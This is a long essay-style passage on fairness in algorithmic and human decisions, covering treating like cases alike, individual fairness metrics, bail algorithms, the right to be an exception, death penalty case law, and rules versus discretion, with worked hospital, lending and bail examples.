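Another reply is that Westen's argument works only if every decision is correct. Christopher Peters (1997) agreed that the traditional principle is a tautology, but he identified a version that is not, in which treating one person a certain way is itself a reason to treat a similar person the same way. Suppose a hospital has wrongly refused an operation to nine patients, and a tenth just like them arrives. Everything about the tenth patient favours operating, but under this version the nine refusals count as a reason to refuse again.

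Thomsen adds that this reason must grow stronger with the share of like cases already treated that way. Otherwise a single exception would count as much as the long practice it departed from. Understood this way, the principle has content, but it makes a difference mainly where following it means repeating a mistake. Peters and Thomsen both reject it for related reasons.

### The principle as a formula

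Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the principle a mathematical form, which computer scientists call individual fairness. Their system may use chance, so it assigns each person x a set of probabilities M(x), one for each possible outcome. A measure d(x, y), running from 0 to 1, states how different two people are for the task at hand. For every pair of people, the system must satisfy

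D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

D is the difference between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, D is the gap between the two people's chances of a yes. If two patients are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of getting an operation, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. Patients at distance 0 must have equal chances, and patients at distance 1 can have any chances. Within these limits, the system's owner can pursue any goal, such as profit or survival.

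The hospital's rule of operating only when the risk of death is under 5% fails this test if patients with nearly the same risk count as nearly alike. A patient at 4.9% is certain to get the operation and one at 5.1% is certain not to, so their chances differ by 1. If each percentage point of risk counts as a distance of 0.25, the hospital would have to lower the chance of an operation gradually to pass, for instance from 100% at a risk of 3% to zero at 7%, and few patients would welcome having their surgery decided by lottery.

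The moral judgment lies entirely in the choice of the distance measure d. If d depends only on the entries in the form, a patient who refuses blood and one who accepts it can be at distance 0, and any tailoring for the refusal breaks the condition, but if d counts the refusal as a large difference, the surgeon can tailor without breaking it. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that the public should be able to see and dispute it. They say their mathematics does not establish whether the measure is correct.

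Computer scientists have therefore run into Westen's objection again. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that defining the measure seems to require solving a difficult fairness problem first. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the principle of consistency empty for the same reason. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) argues that people have competing ideas of what makes two individuals similar, some involving subjective or personal matters that are hard to measure.

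*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes obtaining a measure of similarity from a fair-minded human arbiter, who would judge how similar people are to a few representative individuals. A program would then extend those judgments to everyone else. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, warns that such a program may learn the arbiter's unconscious biases. He also doubts that a single scale can always combine the values involved. For example, it is hard to say whether refusing blood transfusions makes a patient more different from the average patient than being twenty years older does.

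The formula also never requires anyone to treat two people differently. Fleisher gives the example of a college admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. The system satisfies the formula, but capable applicants can still complain that it is unfair. A surgical calculator with no field for recording that a patient refuses blood transfusions could also satisfy it.

### Whether tailoring breaks the principle

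The argument that tailoring is unfair can be set out in four steps.

1. Patients with the same recorded features are like cases.
2. Fairness requires a hospital to treat like cases alike.
3. Tailoring gives some patients a different treatment from others with the same recorded features.
4. Tailoring is therefore unfair.

Step 1 is false whenever the record omits a relevant fact, such as a refusal of blood. Most people accept step 2, at least as one consideration among others, and step 3 is true more or less by definition.

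A better argument is to compare patients who share the unrecorded fact. Suppose two patients both refuse blood, but only one has a doctor who asks. The right plan is the same for both, and which doctor each has is not a relevant difference, so the hospital has failed to treat like cases alike. It has failed because its doctors tailor unevenly, and the problem would disappear if they all asked.

Suppose twenty patients share a relevant fact that the algorithm ignores, so its recommendation is wrong for all of them. If every doctor follows the recommendation, all twenty get the same wrong treatment. If ten of the patients have a doctor who asks about the fact and changes the treatment accordingly, those ten get the right treatment and the other ten still get the wrong one. More patients are then treated correctly, but patients with the same relevant fact are no longer treated alike.

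Twenty patients make 190 possible pairs, and counting the pairs that get different treatment shows how the two change as more doctors ask.

| Patients whose doctor asks | Treated correctly | Pairs treated differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 15 | 15 | 75 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

Like cases are treated least alike when the reform is half finished. The hospital has to pass through this stage to get from treating everyone wrongly to treating everyone correctly, unless it can change every doctor's practice at once.

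Hart also held that different cases should be treated differently, and the hospital was already breaching that principle before any doctor tailored treatment. If it has 980 other patients who lack the fact and for whom the recommendation is right, giving the twenty the same treatment as those 980 creates 19,600 pairs of unlike patients treated alike. When ten doctors ask, that number falls to 9,800. Tailoring also creates 100 pairs of like patients treated differently, but the total is still only 9,900 breaches, about half as many as before. Someone who cares only about treating like cases alike will not count this improvement, and Thomsen notes that accepting one half of Hart's idea does not logically commit anyone to the other.

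### Whether equal error is worth keeping

The hospital could restore equal treatment by forbidding its doctors to ask, but then ten patients would lose the right treatment and the other ten would gain nothing. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Derek Parfit made it a well-known objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If half the population is blind, blinding the other half would make people more equal without helping anyone. Anyone who values equality for its own sake seems to have to call this an improvement in at least one respect, which many people find absurd.

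Thomsen applies the objection to like treatment by imagining a court that decides every case unjustly but with perfect consistency. It then handles one case as it should, by accident and without anyone noticing. Thomsen stipulates that this leaves nobody better or worse off, so only the procedure differs. He thinks the court has nothing to regret, and concludes that consistency gives no reason to repeat an injustice, not even a weak reason that other considerations outweigh.

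Thomsen reports that one reviewer of the paper had the opposite intuition. Alfonso Ruiz Miguel offers a counterexample in which an office is supposed to issue certificates the next day but usually does so within five minutes. After an argument, an official follows the rule and makes one man come back the next day, which seems unfair. Thomsen replies that we are reacting to the official's spite and the man's frustration, and that the man ends up worse off than everybody else instead of being brought level with them.

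That reply is convincing about the certificate, but unequal treatment in real institutions often comes with spite, frustration and loss, all of which Thomsen had to remove from the example of the court. People who learn that a hospital treated others like them better may lose trust in it, and that loss of trust is a harm even if inequality is not bad in itself.

Thomsen thinks following past practice can be useful because it saves time and lets one decision-maker draw on the judgment of many. If eleven doctors independently have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. But this is little help to the twenty patients, because the earlier decisions all came from one algorithm that left out the same fact, so twenty of them are no better as evidence than one.

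The levelling-down objection also assumes that treating ten patients correctly does not harm the other ten. That is plausible for a question about blood, but not when patients compete for something scarce. Suppose the twenty patients need a transplant, ten organs are available, and the allocation formula gives each patient a 50% chance. If ten doctors obtain extra priority for their patients because of the shared fact, those patients get all the organs and the other ten have no chance. Withdrawing the extra priority would then help the other ten, so it would not be levelling down.

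### When consistency is the problem

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue in *Proceed with Caution* that an algorithm can itself breach the like-cases principle. They imagine a mortgage lender whose algorithm accurately predicts who will fail to repay. Applicant A is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. B and C are a couple in a district that lenders historically refused to serve and that has underfunded schools and a polluting highway. D presents the same credit risk as the others but has suffered no comparable injustice.

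Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that the algorithm does not treat like cases alike, although it appears to because it turns down all four applicants. Injustice helped to cause both the facts on A's application and her difficulty in repaying, but the algorithm uses only those facts and her risk of not repaying. It therefore treats A as equivalent to D. More accurate predictions would not help, because the predictions are already right.

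This conclusion depends on whether the cause of a risk is relevant to a loan. A lender who cares only about repayment can say that the four applicants are alike, and a loan that A cannot repay might leave her worse off. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also need the claim that lenders should avoid compounding past injustice, which they defend as part of a broader idea of procedural justice. The underlying dispute is about what the applicants are owed, as Westen would have predicted. But hardly anyone would deny that a patient's refusal of blood is relevant, so the charge against an algorithm that misses it is much easier to accept.

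Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want people to question an algorithm's judgments of similarity and to gather more information when uncertain. They argue that only humans have the deliberative abilities this requires. A language model that could read A's explanation of her employment gaps might be able to represent the difference between her and D, though someone would still have to decide whether that difference should affect the loan. Human scrutiny also has the weakness shown in the twenty-patient example. If only some loan officers look into the reasons for an applicant's risk, applicants like A will get different answers depending on who handles the file.

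Consistency can do a different kind of harm when many institutions use the same algorithm. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary decision does not necessarily wrong the person it misjudges. Someone turned down by one lender for an arbitrary reason can try another, but if every lender uses the same algorithm, that person can be turned down everywhere for the same reason.

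Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to five lenders, and every lender wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, only about three people are rejected by all five. If the lenders share an algorithm, all five reject the same 2,000 people. There are 10,000 wrongful rejections in both cases, but the shared algorithm concentrates them on fewer people.

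Human overrides could spread the mistakes out again. If staff at each lender independently approved half of those 2,000 applicants, only about 63 would still be rejected by every lender. Each lender would be treating like applicants differently, but the applicants as a group would be much better off. The benefit would be smaller if staff at all the lenders tended to approve the same kinds of applicant. It also doesn't extend to bail hearings, because a defendant cannot simply go to another court.

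### How much discretion divides like cases

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between decisions that ought to be the same. They describe a test at an insurance company in which underwriters, who set premiums, independently priced the same written cases. The premiums set by a typical pair of underwriters differed by 55% of their average, as would premiums of $9,500 and $16,700. Executives had expected about 10%. Among staff who valued claims, the typical difference was 43%.

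The underwriters all read the same file, so private information cannot explain why they disagreed. In ordinary work, disagreement might arise because one underwriter knows something the others don't, for example from visiting the factory that wants insurance. A test with written cases therefore measures how inconsistently people use shared facts, but not how much of the variation in real decisions is unjustified.

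Critics also object that some variation reflects reasonable disagreement about values. An insurer loses business if a premium is too high and money if it is too low, so underwriters have a sensible target. But two judges may weigh a defendant's liberty against public safety differently and both be acting within the law. The defendant still has reason to complain that the outcome depends on the judge, but it is harder to say that either judge made an error.

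Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein do not claim that reducing noise is always an improvement. They measure total error as the square of the bias (the average error) plus the square of the noise (the spread around that average). For the twenty patients, suppose a wrong treatment counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0. Before anyone tailors, the bias is 1 and the noise is 0, for a total of 1. When ten doctors ask, the bias and the noise are both 0.5, so the total error halves to 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5, even though the noise has gone up.

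Kentucky judges responded unevenly to a recommendation, and the results for defendants differed by race. From June 2011, state law recommended release without money bail for anyone who scored below 14 on a risk scale that ran to 24. Judges could already find out whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, but the recommendation was new. According to Albright, they could easily override it by giving a reason such as "flight risk" over the telephone.

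Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants who scored below 14 with higher-scoring defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. The analysis by race covered 142,089 cases. Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to avoid money bail. The law raised that chance by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

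Black defendants also had higher scores on average. If judges had followed the recommendation every time, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference in the policy's effect arose between judges, not within a single judge's courtroom. Judges who saw more Black defendants tended to respond less to the recommendation. When Albright allowed for each judge's response, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

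An invented example shows how this can happen. One judge sees 90 white and 10 Black defendants and follows the recommendation for 80% of each group. Another sees 50 of each and follows it for 40% of each group. Neither judge favours white defendants, but across the two courts, 66% of white defendants and 47% of Black defendants get the recommended bail.

The study does not show which overrides were mistakes, since some judges may have had good reasons that the score did not capture. The law also required discussion of the risk level, which may explain part of the change. The 2025 version of Albright's paper attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient bail near the cut-off to the recommendation itself, and omits the comparison by race from its main text.

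Defendants of both races were more likely to avoid money bail after the change. Repealing the recommendation might have closed the new racial gap, but it would have done so by making bail harsher for both groups. If the judges who responded least had followed the recommendation more often, more Black defendants would have been released without paying, which would have narrowed the gap.

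## Individual justice and the claim to be an exception

If the twenty patients have a fact in common and every doctor ignores it, none of them can complain of being treated worse than the others, but each can still complain that nobody looked at her case. That complaint is a demand for individual justice, which means judging a case on its own merits and not only as a member of a class. The demand doesn't depend on what anyone else received.

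### Equity as a correction of general rules

Aristotle gave the classic account of this demand in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A law has to use general terms, but on some matters no general statement is right every time. The lawgiver therefore words the law to suit most cases, knowing it will not suit all. When the wording gives the wrong result in a case, the judge should correct it as the lawgiver would have done if present. Aristotle calls this correction equity and compares it to the soft lead ruler that masons bent to the shape of each stone. He blames neither the law nor the lawgiver for the misfit, because human conduct varies too much for any general wording to fit every case.

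The hospital's 5% limit on the risk of death can fail in this way for the patient who faces a 6% risk if she has surgery without blood and a 20% risk if she has no surgery. The people who wrote the limit wanted to protect patients from dangerous operations, so they would presumably have allowed this one. A surgeon who operates for that reason is correcting the protocol in Aristotle's sense, but one who operates because he finds 5% too cautious for everybody is replacing the protocol with his own.

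Equity of this kind is compatible with the like-cases principle. A lawgiver who would have written an exception for this patient would have written it for anyone in her position, so the next such patient has the same claim. The test is harder to apply to a statistical model, because nobody set its weights by deciding what should happen to a certain kind of patient. A surgeon can ask what the calculator would have predicted with data on people who refuse blood, but the answer depends on medical facts rather than anyone's intentions.

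### Whether individual justice needs a human

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the "individual fairness" of computer scientists is not individual justice at all. Once somebody has chosen the features and the measure of similarity, everyone with the same features gets the same result, because of how earlier people with those features turned out. The groups may be very small, but the model still judges people as members of them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, concludes that only human judgment can serve individual justice. Together the two papers suggest an argument like this:

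1. Individual justice means deciding a case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them.
2. A model decides a case by generalising from earlier ones.
3. A model therefore cannot provide individual justice.
4. A human can look at facts the model does not use, and can consider reasons that nobody foresaw.
5. Only human judgment can therefore provide individual justice.

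Step 1 is a much stricter requirement than Aristotle's, and hardly any decision could satisfy it. For example, a surgeon who thinks an operation is more dangerous if the patient refuses blood is generalising from other patients who bled.

Step 2 is true of both a calculator with twenty fields and a language model, which learned from a great deal of earlier text. But a language model can also read a letter about circumstances that no field covers, so it can do at least some of what step 4 reserves for humans. Judges also generalise from earlier cases, yet the argument excludes machines for generalising and accepts humans because they notice new things. If noticing new things is what matters, then whether a machine can do it well enough has to be tested, and the answer may change.

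Step 5 could rest on responsibility instead. A human judge can answer for a decision, and the defendant can try to persuade the judge before it is final. These are good reasons to have a person in charge, but they don't show that the person's judgment is more individual than the model's.

Human judges vary in how much they tailor their decisions to the individual, and researchers can study this variation. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, train a separate model on each magistrate judge's decisions to see whether the judge follows something like a rule and whether judges agree on which facts matter. If a handful of recorded facts predicts nearly all of a judge's decisions, the judge is probably giving defendants little individual consideration, but may instead be listening carefully and seldom hearing anything that changes the result.

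In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) examines the right to have a human decide, which European law has adopted and American law is moving towards. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq finds every justification for this right inadequate and would prefer a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

Many people nevertheless feel wronged when a machine decides. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), some participants thought it unfair for an algorithm to make any important decision from past data. Decisions seemed less just when the explanation cited a similar earlier case than when it described what changes would have altered the result. People apparently dislike being told that they lost because of someone else's case.

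But people are also easily reassured that a decision is fair. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants rated decisions by an algorithm as less fair than decisions by a human. Even minimal human review of the algorithm's recommendation eliminated this difference, except among Black liberals, for whom it only shrank. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", where nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. A judge who spends ten seconds on a file can hardly give the defendant individual justice, even though a human made the decision.

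Binns also recognises that institutions may distribute human attention unevenly. In the example of the twenty patients, only the ten whose doctors ask about the shared fact get individual justice.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose a right under which anyone who applies a data-driven rule to a person must first take care to rule out that the person is an exception, rather than simply presume that the rule fits. The greater the possible harm, the more care they must take. The right does not require a human to make the decision. Cen and Raghavan base it on dignity, in the sense of respect for what is particular about each person. The right entitles people to proper consideration, but not to the result they want.

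The right involves three factors. Harm is the damage the decision could do to the person. Individualisation is how much relevant information about the person the rule uses. Uncertainty is what remains in doubt, and it can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, or from choices the person has yet to make, and no information available at the time can remove it.

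An invented bail case shows how the factors work together. Suppose an algorithm predicts a 60% chance of misconduct for each of 1,000 defendants, and the prediction is well calibrated. Half of the defendants have someone who will make sure they get to court, and their true risk is 30%, while the true risk for the other half is 90%. The algorithm has no field for whether a defendant has such help, but a clerk could find out with a ten-minute telephone call.

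| | Detain everybody | Call first, then detain the 90% group |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants detained | 1,000 | 500 |
| Detained, but would have behaved well | 400 | 50 |
| Released, and commit misconduct | 0 | 150 |

If a justified detention counts as 1, an unnecessary one as −1 and a release as 0, detaining everybody is worth 200 and calling first is worth 400. Each call is therefore worth a fifth of a justified detention. The possible harm to the defendant is serious, since someone can lose a job after weeks in jail. A call that could prevent this takes only ten minutes, so a court that skips the calls has not taken proportionate care.

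The calls remove the epistemic uncertainty about which group a defendant belongs to, but they can't show which 50 people in the high-risk group would have behaved well. Whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable depends on the harm. If an unnecessary detention is ten times as bad as a justified one is good, the court should detain only people whose risk is above 91%, so it should release even the high-risk group. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of confining a newborn for life because of a prediction that it will commit murder. No information available at birth could make the prediction certain enough to justify that.

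More information does not always reduce uncertainty. In another of their examples, a model that uses a patient's height and weight for every year of life has few similar earlier patients to compare with that patient.

A defendant can claim the right without proving that the algorithm made a mistake. If he is detained, he usually can't prove that, because nobody can see how he would have behaved outside. But he can show that the court never made the call. If the court detains all 1,000 without calling, it violates the right of every one of them, including the 600 who would have committed misconduct. If it calls first and detains only the high-risk group, and the potential harm is serious enough to justify detention despite the remaining doubt, it violates nobody's right, even though it detains 50 people unnecessarily. Cen and Raghavan make the same point with a rule that sentences people by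 tossing a coin, which nobody should use even though it will sometimes give the right answer.

Low-stakes decisions need far less provision for exceptions than high-stakes ones. Suppose a clinic uses an algorithm to choose which patients get a reminder call before an appointment. A usually reliable patient has just started working nights, gets no reminder, oversleeps and has to book again. She was an exception, but the harm was small, and the clinic has probably done enough if any patient can ask for a reminder. It would have to do much more if it used the same algorithm to decide whom to call after an abnormal cancer test.

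The proposal works best when one option is clearly more harmful. Cen and Raghavan say that a decision-maker who is too uncertain should choose the less harmful option. In bail that seems to mean release, although a released defendant may injure someone else. In surgery there may be no cautious option, since the patient can die from the operation or without it. Cen and Raghavan deliberately leave how to measure harm to other work, so the right requires the surgeon to look more closely at the patient's case but doesn't establish what to do if doubt remains.

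They do consider harm to others at a later stage. If a person shows that a decision-maker took too little care, the decision-maker can reply that a different decision would have used significant resources or done disproportionate harm to other people. The person can then try to show that a better procedure would have avoided both. A patient who wants extra priority for a donor organ would probably face the reply about harm, because somebody else would lose the organ.

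### Whether every judgment generalises

The claim to be an exception rests on a common belief that it is wrong to judge someone by a generalisation that is statistically sound but has exceptions. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer attacks this belief in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, quotes his reply that it "may not even be plausible".

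Assessing cases individually still relies on generalisations. Rules about dangerous dogs illustrate this without raising questions of dignity. Suppose one city bans certain breeds and another tests each dog individually. An examiner who passes a dog because it stayed calm is assuming that dogs that stay calm in tests usually stay calm in the street. The examiner has replaced a generalisation about breeds with a better one about test results. Similarly, a judge who releases a defendant for seeming remorseful is relying on a belief about remorseful people, which may well be false. *Differences that make a difference* describes profiling, whether by intuition or by computer, as a universal feature of human thought.

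Judging people by their group is often harmless too. Beeghly imagines a five-year-old who loses her mother in a shop and asks someone in uniform for help. She relies on a stereotype about shop staff but does nothing wrong.

This objection defeats any version of individual justice that forbids generalising, including step 1 of Binns's argument if taken literally. It is weaker against Cen and Raghavan, who ask only for enough care in checking whether a generalisation fits. It also has little bearing on a patient's refusal of blood, which binds the surgeon regardless of what is true of other people who refuse.

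### What treating someone as an individual requires

Schauer's objection means that defenders of individual treatment must define it as something other than avoiding generalisations. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that one person treats another as an individual if the treatment takes into account all the relevant information reasonably available. Statistics count as information, so a surgeon who uses the 4% figure can still treat the patient as an individual, but not if the surgeon fails to ask whether she accepts blood, since asking would be easy.

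This sensibly limits the search for exceptions, since nobody has to find facts that are out of reach. But Beeghly objects that it excuses some people too easily. She imagines a man on a bus who sees gay protesters and silently thinks of them as degenerates. He grew up in a closed sect and has never had access to anything that would correct him. On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, he may be treating the protesters as individuals, and the more sheltered his life has been, the stronger the case that he is.

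The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson thinks the definition misses what is special about the complaint. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, quote his remark that it turns a particular way of wronging someone into a general duty to be careful with evidence. An engineer inspecting a bridge also has that duty, but a careless inspection doesn't disrespect the bridge.

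Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), separates two senses of "treating people as individuals". In the thin sense, it just means deciding case by case with detailed information, which is worth doing only when mistakes would be serious. In the thick sense, it means respecting a person's capacity to shape her own life. He cites a woman who wished her doctor had treated her "as an individual and not as my weight". She felt that the doctor had looked at her as if nothing else about her mattered, and she was probably not asking the doctor to use narrower categories.

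Beeghly describes the two conditions Eidelson sets for the thick sense. The person judging must give reasonable weight to available evidence of how someone has used their autonomy, such as their past choices and achievements. Judgments about that person's choices must also not imply that they are incapable of making them freely. Neither condition requires ignoring a true and relevant fact. A judge may consider how often people with a defendant's record miss court dates, but should also consider that this defendant has held a job and attended every hearing for two years.

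Munch and Knudsen reply that someone can violate a person's autonomy while still treating him as an individual. A jailer who wrongly locks a man up violates his autonomy but may know exactly who he is. They base the requirement on agency instead, so a judgment about someone's conduct has to draw on evidence of what that person believes, wants and intends.

The two older accounts, Lippert-Rasmussen's and Eidelson's, support different kinds of tailoring in the surgeon's case. A surgeon who overlooks severe anaemia has neglected information that a blood test would have supplied, and Lippert-Rasmussen's account explains that failure better. Anaemia is not a choice, so overlooking it does not disrespect the patient's autonomy. A surgeon who knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions, but treats the refusal as merely another risk factor, has used all the information. Eidelson's account explains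 why this is still wrong, because the surgeon has failed to respect the patient's autonomy.

### Paying for what other people did

In criminal law, the objection to judging people by statistics is often more specifically about incentives. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, imagines a concert where 99% of the audience got in without paying. If a court convicts an audience member on that figure alone, whether he bought a ticket makes no difference to the verdict. People who know courts work this way have less reason to obey the law.

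Geddes applies the same reasoning to a pedestrian who is hit by a ride-sharing car. In one version, a witness who is right 80% of the time says it was an Uber. In the other, there is no witness, but 80% of such cars in the area are Ubers. The probability is the same, yet most people would hold Uber liable only in the first version. If market share were enough, Uber would pay for its competitors' accidents, and those competitors would have little reason to drive carefully. Schauer can rightly say that trusting the witness is also a generalisation, but the witness's evidence, unlike the market share, depends on what this driver did.

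An American appeals court made a similar distinction in the case of Charles Shonubi, whom a jury convicted of carrying heroin through a New York airport on a single trip. The sentencing judge found that he had also made seven earlier smuggling trips, and estimated the total amount of heroin by multiplying the amount found on him by eight. After Shonubi appealed successfully, the prosecution offered statistics on other smugglers arrested at the same airport. The appeals court rejected those too, because they described drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi.

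Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), concludes that more personal predictions would not solve the problem, because an algorithm could use hundreds of facts about a defendant and still treat him according to how other people behaved. Jorgensen sees the right to individual treatment as a right to a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits, and sets three conditions for using any fact as a predictor in criminal justice. People must be able to control the fact, they must be able to find out that the authorities use it, and any burden they cannot avoid must bring greater benefits to the people who bear it.

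The bail algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city uses people's convictions, which they have at least some control over, and their age, which they can't control. Jorgensen thinks the most common uses of such tools in bail don't meet the conditions.

If dropping age makes the score less accurate, however, a court that detains the same number of people will detain more who would have behaved well. Jorgensen holds that benefits to the population cannot justify a burden on a particular person, but these extra detainees are also particular people, even if nobody can identify them. The control condition would also make no sense outside punishment and policing. Few patients would want a surgical calculator to ignore their age, because the prediction is meant to help them.

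### The death penalty

Consistency and individual justice conflicted most openly in American death penalty law. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court set aside death sentences that juries had imposed with almost no guidance. Justice Potter Stewart compared these sentences to being struck by lightning, because only a few of the many people guilty of equally terrible crimes received them.

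North Carolina responded by making death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson was sentenced to death although he had waited in a car while others robbed a shop and killed the cashier. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Court struck the law down and required "consideration of the character and record of the individual offender". As Cen and Raghavan recount, automatic sentences had still left room for discretion. Some juries refused to convict murderers because the sentence would be death, and prosecutors could decide who faced the penalty by choosing the charge. In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the Court rejected a law that let judges consider only a short list of reasons for mercy.

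Justice Antonin Scalia argued in *Walton v. Arizona* (1990) that these rulings contradict each other. *Furman* limits a jury's freedom to impose death, while *Woodson* and *Lockett* forbid limits on its freedom to spare a defendant. But these are the same freedom, because if juries may spare any of 100 equally guilty murderers for whatever reason they like, and they spare 80, they have also chosen the 20 who die. Scalia found no constitutional basis for requiring individual consideration and said he would no longer enforce the requirement.

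In *Callins v. Collins* (1994), Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that the two demands conflict, but thought that justice required both. Since the courts could not satisfy both, he concluded that the state could not constitutionally execute anyone, and wrote that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death".

In his dissent in *Walton*, Justice John Paul Stevens had already offered a way to reconcile the demands. The law should first narrow the class of murderers who can receive a death sentence, and juries should then consider each person in it individually. If 1,000 murderers are eligible and juries sentence 100 to death, they spare 900 people whose crimes may be no less serious. If only the 120 worst are eligible and juries sentence 100 to death, they spare 20, which leaves much less room for arbitrary mercy.

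The solution depends on legislatures keeping the class of defendants eligible for the death penalty small, and they have often failed to do so. In *Hidalgo v. Arizona* (2018), a prisoner presented evidence that about 98% of first-degree murder defendants in one Arizona county were eligible.

Discretion over individual cases is also hard to police. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Court considered a study of Georgia cases that found the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for killers of white victims as for killers of Black victims, after allowing for many other differences. The Court upheld Warren McCleskey's sentence, by five votes to four, because he had not proved that anyone had discriminated in his own case. Such bias may be visible only across many cases, so a court that insists on individual proof may never find it.

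Scalia and Blackmun could each escape the conflict by giving something up. Blackmun could give up executions because a state can imprison murderers instead. A hospital has no such alternative, because if it avoids choosing between patients by operating on nobody, it has still made a decision about each of them.

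## General rules, discretion and the cost of deciding case by case

A hospital can set a rule in advance for when to operate, such as the 5% limit on the risk of death, or leave the decision to each surgeon. The limit wrongly rules out surgery for the patient who faces a 6% risk of death with it and a 20% risk without it, and a surgeon who sees this seems to have good reason to operate anyway. Yet hospitals, courts and governments often want people to follow a rule even when it looks wrong in a particular case.

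### How a good rule gives wrong answers

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer uses the example of a restaurant that bans dogs. The owner wants diners to eat in peace, and dogs often bark, beg or run about. The ban is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases its purpose does not, such as a placid dog that would have slept under the table. It is also under-inclusive, because it lets in a customer who shouts into a phone all evening. Any rule simple enough for a waiter to apply at the door has to rely on a rough sign of nuisance, such as being a dog.

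If the hospital's limit is meant to prevent operations that do more harm than good, it also makes two kinds of error. It blocks the helpful operation at 6% risk, and it permits one at 4% risk on a patient who would do just as well without surgery.

The owner could drop the ban and tell the waiter to keep out anything likely to disturb people. The waiter would then have to assess every dog and argue with whoever brought it. Schauer points out that a rule makes a difference only where its wording and its purpose conflict. If the waiter turns away only the dogs that would be a nuisance, the waiter is following the purpose of the ban, and the ban itself makes no difference. The owner can reduce the mistakes by writing a better rule, but if the waiter may correct every mistake, there is no longer a rule.

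### What people gain from a fixed rule

People can plan around a rule. A patient who knows a hospital's limit for surgery can find out early whether it will operate and, if not, look elsewhere. If the decision depends on which surgeon is on duty, she can only guess. Rules also save time, which matters most in emergencies. An ambulance crew with thirty casualties sorts them by a few quick checks, such as breathing and pulse, because people could die while the crew assessed the first few thoroughly.

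A rule can also protect the person who applies it. If surgeons may waive the limit, anxious relatives, senior colleagues and perhaps the hospital's donors will ask them to, and a surgeon without that power can truthfully say that it isn't possible. A fixed limit also makes favouritism harder, including unconscious favouritism, because patients who speak confidently or share the surgeon's background may find it easier to seem special when exceptions are allowed. It doesn't stop people from influencing the rule while it is being written.

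Exceptions also encourage people to present themselves as exceptional. If an exception is worth $10,000 to an applicant and costs $500 to apply for, anyone with more than a 5% chance of getting it has a reason to try. Suppose ten people warrant an exception and all of them apply. A reviewer approves 90% of them and wrongly approves 10% of other applicants. If twenty others apply, the reviewer grants nine exceptions correctly and two wrongly. If 200 others apply, the same error rate raises the number of wrong approvals to twenty.

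People can also exploit a rule if they control the fact it depends on. American liver allocation used to give priority to patients in intensive care. Federal prosecutors alleged that in the late 1990s three Chicago hospitals exaggerated how ill some patients were to move them up the list, and the hospitals settled in 2003. By then the allocation system had switched to a formula based mainly on blood tests, whose results are harder for doctors to manipulate.

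### The charge of rule-worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made the classic objection to following a rule in such cases in 1956. Suppose a rule gives the best result 99 times out of 100, and somebody knows that this case is the exception. The only reason to have the rule is that it usually gives good results, and here it will not. Smart called following the rule anyway "rule-worship".

One reply is that the person may be wrong. Many people who feel sure they have found the one case in a hundred that warrants an exception are dealing with one of the other 99, and their mistaken exceptions can cancel the gain from the good ones. But this reply does not apply to a surgeon who is right and has good evidence.

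The other reply is that a rule open to reconsideration in every case is not a rule. A surgeon who asks each time whether following the limit would be best does all the work the limit was meant to save, and her patients cannot rely on the limit. This is correct, but it shows only that we have to choose between fixed rules and case-by-case judgment. Smart could answer that we should treat rules as rough guides and accept the extra work. Whether that is wise depends on how well people judge individual cases and how much work the judging takes, so the answer may differ between a transplant surgeon and a traffic officer.

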